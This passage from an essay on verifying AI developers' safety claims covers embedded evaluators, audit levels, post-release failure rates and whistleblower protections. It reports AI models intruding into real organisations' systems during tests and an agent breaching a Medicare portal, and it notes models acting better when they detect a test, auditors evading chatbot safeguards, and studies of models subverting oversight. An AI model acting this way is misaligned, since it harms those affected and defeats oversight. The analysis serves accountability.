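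METR's record is a partial answer to the first complaint. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but said publicly that Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. It also found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". An evaluator mainly anxious to please would probably have left that out. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR in, and no law appears to stop the company from ending the arrangement after a report it dislikes.

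### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the company's commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

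Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the people who control them. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the model's reasoning. Apollo plans two public reports. Under its general policy, set out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients for a fair market fee that never depends on the outcome.

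OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

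Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a shorter and narrower pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its work.

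The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. Under these terms, a public report could not have described the behaviour of the models that broke into Hugging Face while they remained internal. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings and can demand changes, but hospitals and banks will not see those findings.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. METR can choose what to prioritise, within the limits of that run and the access the two have agreed. METR and OpenAI also intend to assess OpenAI's monitoring, though that agreement is still preliminary.

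Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. This looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of starting small. OpenAI has to protect secrets worth billions of dollars, and it voluntarily let in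 four organisations at once.

It doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee with bad news may not want the company to know she is talking to them, particularly after it dismissed three safety researchers in October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

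Transluce is probably the most convincing source, because it has little reason to offend its host and still wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism but welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision publicly while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo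 was supposed to examine.

Outsiders can't settle this, but they can compare it with the November announcement, in which OpenAI promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models" for the *first* stage of its work. The word "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion over which models to include, but "models" means more than one. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, it falls short even of what OpenAI promised for the first stage, and Chen's point about initial access does not explain the difference. If Chen is right, OpenAI could easily show it by publishing what it offered.

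We know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. A developer can grant this right without revealing trade secrets, and it stops a restricted assessment from passing for a thorough one. A buyer should be very reluctant to rely on any outside assessment if the assessor lacks this right.

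Apollo Research had warned of this problem in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026). It said that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a model is not enough. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it. An outsider who can only send the model questions cannot check those procedures.

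### How much assurance an audit gives

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of questions to a full investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a minimum for all advanced AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

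AAL-3 and AAL-4 remove more of the remaining assumptions. Only AAL-4 lets auditors rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about something important. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they call for research to change that.

A company that has falsified test results could, in principle, pass an honest audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2, because the auditors still take some of its information on trust. Such audits help catch honest errors and wishful thinking, and they make fraud harder, but a buyer should not treat them as proof that there was none. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. The OpenAI pilots are harder to place, since each covers only a small part of the company.

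Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, serving some of the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. Because AI systems change quickly, an audit's findings would expire once their assumptions no longer held.

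The many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work and influence if auditing became standard. This is a reason to be a little sceptical about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt the levels themselves, which place current practice at the bottom of the scale.

### Putting government evaluators inside

A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft had one Republican backer in early December and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A company could not remove the evaluators after a bad report, so the objection about authority that Gyges raised against METR would not apply to them.

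OpenAI has argued that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. The first claim has some merit, because few people can do the work and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. But a government can hire outside specialists, as the Gujarat researchers hired technical agencies for the back-checks. The second claim is much weaker while OpenAI and Apollo are arguing about what Apollo may see.

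Government evaluators would have problems of their own. The American government wants AI for its armed forces, so it could be in the same position as the Soviet army, which needed the goods its officers were supposed to refuse. The government can also deprive its own testers of resources, as the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office showed. The evaluators would therefore need a protected budget and the right to publish their findings, or at least to send them to Congress without asking permission.

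### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays the tester | Who selects the tester | Access | Who controls publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Three one-day visits a year | Report goes to plant and regulator | Regulator can close the plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Central pool | Random assignment | Same visits, plus back-checks | Same | Same |
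| Soviet military representatives | Armed forces | Armed forces | Permanent place in the factory | Armed forces and state | Could refuse the goods |
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly donors | Anthropic | Employee-like | METR, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Usually the client | OpenAI | Four months, scope disputed | Apollo, but OpenAI can seek redactions | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee from OpenAI | OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | None |
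| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government | Evaluators inside the company | For Congress to settle | Regulator could block a model |

AI companies have made the most progress on access. METR's team at Anthropic can probably learn more in a month than a Gujarat auditor learned in three visits. The companies have done much less about selection, since the developer decides whom to invite in each current arrangement. Refusing a fee, as Transluce does, removes only part of the pressure this puts on evaluators, because an unpaid evaluator still needs an invitation to test the next model.

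A pool like the one in Gujarat would deal with both problems. A levy of 0.1% on developers' revenue would raise about $40 million a year from OpenAI alone. A public body could use the money to pay accredited evaluators and assign them to developers by lot. With so few qualified organisations, the lottery would sometimes pick one with close ties to the developer, and the body would have to exclude it and draw again. Keeping the voluntary arrangements would also be wise, because a team that has worked with a company for years knows where to look for problems.

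Random assignment may achieve little unless someone can act on a bad report. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant and the Soviet officer could refuse a gun, but an embedded evaluator can only tell the company, its board or the public. Reporting can still work when a company cares about its reputation or is about to sell shares. It works less well when the important evidence is secret, because the company can dispute a conclusion that nobody else can check.

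Buyers can arrange some of this themselves. If 50 hospitals considering the dose assistant each put $2,000 into a common fund, they would have $100,000 to spend on a test. They could choose a team at random from several qualified ones, pay it the same fee whatever it found, and have different pharmacists rescore a random fifth of the answers without seeing the first scores. The developer would have to supply the version it intended to sell and agree beforehand that the hospitals could publish the result. It might refuse a single hospital, but refusing 50 customers would be harder. If the assistant failed, they could all decline to buy it.

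## Comparing test results with failures after release

Even the best independent tester sees a system for a limited time, under conditions someone chose. After release, thousands of people use it for their own purposes. Ordinary use is the hardest check to rig because the developer can't choose these users' questions or rely on all of them to keep quiet about failures. For example, a nurse who gets a dangerous answer about a dose has the answer on her screen, and the hospital has its own record of what happened to the patient.

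Developers can still interfere with this comparison. They usually hold the logs, write the incident reports and decide which events count as failures. They can also build a product that behaves well only in tests, so that nobody has a reason to examine its ordinary use until it has been on sale for years.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify that the car meets federal pollution limits, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. In the official test, the car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. From its 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen installed software in some diesel cars that recognised this test, partly by monitoring the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

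During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it made them much less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software.

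The Volkswagens would have passed the official test however often an honest laboratory repeated it. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed them by measuring exhaust on the road, using portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW. The BMW mostly kept to the emissions limit, while the Volkswagens exceeded it by roughly 5 to 35 times. Hills and heavy traffic raise any car's emissions, so without the BMW for comparison, Volkswagen could have blamed them for the whole gap.

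Regulators began asking questions after this analysis appeared in 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator retested them and found that the update had done little. The company admitted what it had done only when regulators would not certify its 2016 models. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September 2015, more than a year after the road tests.

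Nobody can trace an individual death to these cars, so researchers have to estimate the number. They multiply the extra pollution per mile by the miles driven, model where the pollution goes, and apply known links between exposure and early death. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the cars sold in the United States had caused about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range from 10 to 150. In 2017 a team led by Guillaume Chossière estimated about 1,200 early deaths in Europe from the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany. Barrett's figure is about one death for every 8,000 cars, a rate that no owner or hospital could have noticed.

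Some AI models also behave better when they recognise a test, and they can do so without anyone having programmed them to.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

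Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and describe what happened before, during and after it. The next morning, Cruise employees told NHTSA about the crash on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video that day, but its written report and its follow-up report on 11 October both left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

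The first two reports left out the part of the crash for which Cruise was most to blame. Anyone who read only those reports would have thought the taxi braked but could not avoid a woman thrown in front of it. Cruise handed over a video of the missing part on the same day that it left it out of a report, which is a little odd if the company meant to hide it. Even so, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record to influence the investigation. Researchers who count crashes generally work from the written reports, so for a month they would have recorded this one wrongly, whatever NHTSA's staff had seen on video.

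Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. The California Public Utilities Commission had also accused it of giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. That cost Cruise another $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing its business cost Cruise far more. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

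### Incidents that came to light late

An accurate report can also arrive too late to help the people who needed it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company discovered the intrusions months afterwards, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. Because the intrusions affected real organisations, they belong in any count of harm outside the laboratory, even though they happened during tests.

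Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the number of runs it reviewed, which lets outsiders calculate a rate. According to TechSpot, the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, because the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth intrusion, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported another from its own testing, so the July count was incomplete. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This access gives METR a chance to find cases that Anthropic missed.

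Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. A government official who counted such breaches in August would therefore have missed this one. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

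Delays like these make recent products look safer than older ones. Suppose half of all incidents take more than three months to surface. A buyer who compares a model released three months ago with one released two years ago will see less than half of the new model's incidents and nearly all of the old one's. To avoid this, she can count only incidents that became known within, say, 90 days of each model's release.

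### Comparing two failure rates

To compare a test with ordinary use, a buyer needs the number of failures and the number of uses in each. Suppose the developer of the dose assistant reports four dangerous answers to 2,000 test questions, a rate of 0.2%. The hospitals then draw 5,000 questions at random from those asked on the wards, and pharmacists find 40 dangerous answers, a rate of 0.8%.

If the two underlying rates were the same, the 44 dangerous answers would be spread roughly in proportion to the questions. The test had 2,000 of the 7,000 questions, so it should have had 12 or 13 of the dangerous answers instead of four. Statisticians measure how surprising such a gap is by dividing it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

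*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions, and *p* is the combined rate, 44/7,000 or about 0.63%. The gap is 0.6 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.21, so *z* is about 2.9. If the assistant were equally dangerous in both settings, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 240 comparisons.

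Smaller samples may not settle the question. One failure in 500 test questions and four in 500 real ones give the same two rates, but *z* is only 1.3, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

The hospitals need to sample the questions rather than just wait for complaints. If nurses notice and report one dangerous answer in ten, the 5,000 questions will produce about four complaints. The apparent rate would then be 0.08%, making the assistant look safer on the wards than it did in the test.

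A large *z* means only that chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Before suspecting the developer, the hospitals should rule out innocent causes, starting with a different mix of questions. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers to 0.1% of questions about adults and 1.1% of questions about children. If a tenth of the test questions concern children, its overall rate of dangerous answers is 0.2%. In a hospital where 70% of questions concern children, the same assistant's rate is 0.8%. The hospitals can check for this by comparing their rates with the test rates separately for adults and children. If the gap disappears, the developer reported its result accurately, although the test was a bad guide for a children's hospital.

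The developer may also have updated the assistant since the test, or the hospital may have connected it to different records. The buyer should count failures separately for each version. If the failure rate jumped on the day of an update, the test results may have been accurate for the old version.

Pharmacists on the wards may simply be better at spotting mistakes than the developer's scorers, because they can look up the patient's kidney function and the scorers couldn't. To find out, the same pharmacists should score a mixture of answers from the test and answers from the wards without knowing which is which. They should have the same kinds of information about the patients in both sets, or they will be able to tell from the records which answers came from the wards.

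If the gap remains after these checks, the outsider can rerun the original test on the version that the developer saved. Suppose the assistant now fails 0.8% of the questions. The reported 0.2% then looks wrong, and the developer should explain it from its logs. If the rerun gives 0.2% again, the developer probably recorded the result honestly, but the test questions may be too easy, or the assistant may treat them differently from ordinary questions. Volkswagen's cars would have passed a rerun because their software detected the test conditions. So the outsider should also have nurses type test questions during ordinary use and check whether the assistant still answers them as well.

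### Waymo's crash rate

The best published example of a failure rate in use comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its comparison figure of 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% rarer, though Waymo had only about three of them. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

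Waymo made several adjustments so that the two rates would be comparable. It has to report very minor crashes to the government, while many drivers never report theirs, so Waymo compares only crashes serious enough to appear reliably in both sets of records. It counts crashed vehicles on both sides, because two human drivers who hit each other make two crashed vehicles but one crash. It also leaves freeways out of the human figure and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could make its cars look much safer by comparing its Phoenix taxis with San Francisco's drivers.

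Waymo produced the analysis and gains from the result, so a reader should look for assumptions that favour the company. For example, the analysis assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, and it raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The analysis doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

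Outsiders have checked some of this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute funded by car insurers, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. IIHS removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. Among those, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where its cars drove few miles, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

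This is good evidence, but it is not fully independent, because the researchers relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. A company could mislead both analyses by leaving crashes out of its reports, or by omitting details of a crash, as Cruise did. But Waymo faces daily penalties if it breaks the federal reporting order, and the people its cars hit can go to the police. I think hidden injury crashes are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since Waymo would have had to hide more than 800 of them.

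IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. It counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that a person would probably have reported, but without the mileage, that count does not show whether Cruise's record was good or bad. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise fixed this for that company alone, by requiring regular reports of its mileage in each zip code, its software updates and its known traffic violations. Companies with good records are more likely to publish their mileage voluntarily, so the published rates probably make the industry as a whole look safer than it is.

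### The GAO's covert tests of chatbots

Some failures never appear in complaints because the user, such as a criminal seeking help from a chatbot, wanted the dangerous answer. Investigators can look for these failures by posing as ordinary customers, which also prevents the developer from giving them a more cautious version than the public gets.

In spring 2026, the GAO tested the four most used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 November. The auditors randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans, each in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the plans feasible after it did research and surveillance and interviewed experts.

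The platforms' safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the auditors got round them with common techniques. The GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken. Officials from the four companies generally said they would continue to improve safety.

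Four successes in four attempts is a small sample, but it is evidence against a low success rate. A team like the GAO's with less than a 47% chance of success on each platform would have succeeded on all four less than 5% of the time (0.47⁴). This estimate applies to patient investigators with access to experts, and a typical criminal might do worse. The GAO identified the platforms only by letter, so buyers can't tell which company did worst. The companies may also have changed their models between the spring and November.

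Repeated rewording can defeat even a model that refuses nearly every request, so the result doesn't imply that any developer falsified its safety tests. A refusal rate is based on individual requests, whereas the GAO in effect counted determined attackers. Buyers worried about attackers should ask for a rate based on attackers, such as the share of skilled testers who got past the model's safeguards within 12 hours.

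### What AI developers have to report

No leading AI developer appears to publish a table like Waymo's, showing how many conversations or tasks each model handled, how many went dangerously wrong, and how that compares with a comparison group. Outsiders also lack regular figures on how many conversations staff checked, how many complaints users made, and how often people bypassed the safeguards. A developer can publish failure rates without revealing private conversations. Dangerous answers are harder to recognise than crashes, but a developer can pay people to score a random sample, as the hospitals did with their 5,000 questions.

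The law does not fill the gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. For example, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so an intrusion like Anthropic's, with no known injuries, would probably not qualify on that ground. The state also keeps individual reports confidential.

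The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act does not require developers to report how much people use their models, so a regulator who received ten reports about one model and two about another could not tell from those counts which was more dangerous.

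Both laws also depend on the developer noticing the incident. If the deadline starts at discovery, an intrusion may go unreported for months because nobody has found it, and companies have a slight incentive not to look. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to review a random sample of their logs every month and report the sample size and their findings.

Without waiting for a regulator, hospitals can keep their own copies of the questions and answers, and contractually require the developer to announce each update and report known failures at other customers within a few days. If 50 hospitals each checked 100 random answers a month, their 5,000 combined checks would be enough to detect the gap in the example above within the first month.

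## Protecting those who report falsification and penalising it

If hospitals find that an AI assistant fails four times as often on the wards as it did in its test, they know something is wrong, but not whether anyone lied. People who falsify a result together usually make their records agree, as the farms and the purchasing office in Ovruch did for 2,000 tons of missing potatoes. An employee who took part or worked nearby can quickly explain what an auditor might miss even after a month.

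*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than journalists, auditors or the stock-market regulator did. The share is probably higher for frauds that need several people's silence, because outsiders see little of those. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties after they spoke up.

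### Soviet whistleblowers

Soviet leaders praised citizens who reported dishonest managers. In the late 1950s the party's control commission received over 10,000 petitions a year about injustices and abuses of all kinds. It investigated about 1,000 of them and sent the rest back to local authorities, so a complaint about a false plan report could reach officials who had helped write the report.

According to Harrison's summary of his work, Nicholas Lampert studied Soviet whistleblowers in the 1980s and found that they had little to gain and a lot to lose. Most complained about a colleague or an immediate boss, who could punish them long before anyone in Moscow replied. The authorities knew retaliation was normal but failed to prevent it. Whistleblowers were presumably also easy to discredit, because nearly everyone had broken some rule to get the work done.

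The people they reported were usually punished lightly. In four out of five proven party cases, the worst penalty was a transfer to another job, which might be as good as the old one. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven, and some prosecutors dropped the charges because the manager had left the post. Harrison thinks the party was reluctant to lose experienced managers, who were scarce and had often lied about meeting a plan that was impossible.

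Courts were much harsher during the crackdown that began in 1946. In four months they convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted, and four defendants in the campaign received death sentences. Even then, political value seems to have helped some defendants. Ringleaders tried in the Russian republic received sentences nearly two years shorter than those tried elsewhere for comparable frauds, and senior officials who had known about a fraud rarely stood trial beside the manager. Harrison had only 59 trials to work with, and the courts may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. He found no such pattern in the party investigations, because the investigators forgave almost everybody.

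A government could be similarly reluctant to punish an AI developer whose models its armed forces use, and a developer may not want to lose a researcher who is hard to replace.

### Paying people to report fraud

The United States offers some whistleblowers a large reward. Under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union army, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the federal government. A company found liable owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

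The whistleblower files the lawsuit in secret and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to investigate before the company sees the complaint, and it often takes years. If the department takes over the case and wins, she normally receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25 to 30% if she wins. An employer that retaliates against her must give her job back and pay double the wages she lost.

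Aaron Westrick was research director at Second Chance, which made bulletproof vests from a Japanese fibre called Zylon. He warned his employer that the fibre weakened in heat and humidity, and he sued in 2004. The government alleged that Toyobo, which made the fibre, had published misleading data about how fast Zylon weakened. Toyobo paid $66 million in 2018 without admitting liability, and Westrick received almost $5.8 million, 14 years after he sued.

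In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion and whistleblowers filed 1,297 lawsuits, both records. Most of the money came from health care, where the government pays many of the bills.

Rewards seem to make people more willing to report. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the Act often applies, but only 14% in other industries. The sample included few health-care cases, and hospitals differ from other businesses, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that successful lawsuits with $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare about $19 billion over five years, mainly because other companies stopped billing in the same way.

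The reward may matter less as a motive than as insurance against a ruined career. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the Act, and all of them denied that the reward had motivated them. People tend to deny such motives, but 18 of the 22 who had worked for the companies had first tried to get the problem fixed internally, which suggests that they didn't only want the reward.

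Rewards also attract weak claims. The Justice Department has historically joined only about a quarter of these lawsuits, and the ones it declines bring in a small share of the money. The department has limited staff, so a declined case isn't necessarily a bad one. But some recent filings come from firms that search public billing data for suspicious patterns and have no inside knowledge, and companies have to pay lawyers to defend themselves even when they have done nothing wrong. A reward scheme for AI would need someone technically competent to sort the complaints.

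### Why the Act rarely covers AI safety claims

The False Claims Act covers false claims for government money, whereas a system card is normally a statement to the public. If the company behind the dose assistant invents 180 test results, the Act will usually not apply when it sells the assistant to a private hospital, but might when it sells to a federal veterans' hospital.

Even then, the false result must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if officials pay a supplier they know has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter. So a government buyer should name the safety test in the contract, state the pass mark, and make payment conditional on an accurate report. Vague references to "responsible AI" would be much harder to enforce.

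Whistleblowers could also report false statements to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth over $1 million. An AI company that hid a failed safety test while selling shares could fall under these rules if a reasonable investor would have cared about the result. As the leading developers sell more shares to the public, reporting to the SEC may become more useful than suing under the False Claims Act.

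### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None has accused the company of falsifying a test. Their case is relevant because two of them had been helping to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

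OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it had discovered a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company denied ever dismissing employees for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

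The researchers had published their own account the day before. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason, given orally but not in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues argue that the investigation was unprecedented, that internal policies were "being developed in real time", and that Korbak did his best to follow them as they stood at the time.

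The letter gives different explanations for the other two. Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove this access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny being the source of a September news story about OpenAI's models.

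Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, and nobody seems to dispute that Korbak's job included talking to METR. They disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether anyone broke them. It isn't certain that the METR contacts were the reason, since Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had a clear general policy on confidential information but no clear procedure for an investigation in which an outsider needed some of that information. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the policy, the messages and the findings of the internal inquiry.

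One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, has not come true so far. OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it announced in November.

### Why unclear rules silence people

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An employee who knows only that the three talked to outsiders and lost their jobs, and not what they did wrong, has to guess which conversations are safe.

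Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that telling an outside assessor about a suspicious test result will get her fired, and that she would then lose shares and pay worth two years' salary. Her expected loss from telling the assessor is a tenth of a year's salary, more than a month's pay, and she gains nothing personally. Many decent people would leave it to somebody else to mention.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms and released former employees from most of the promises.

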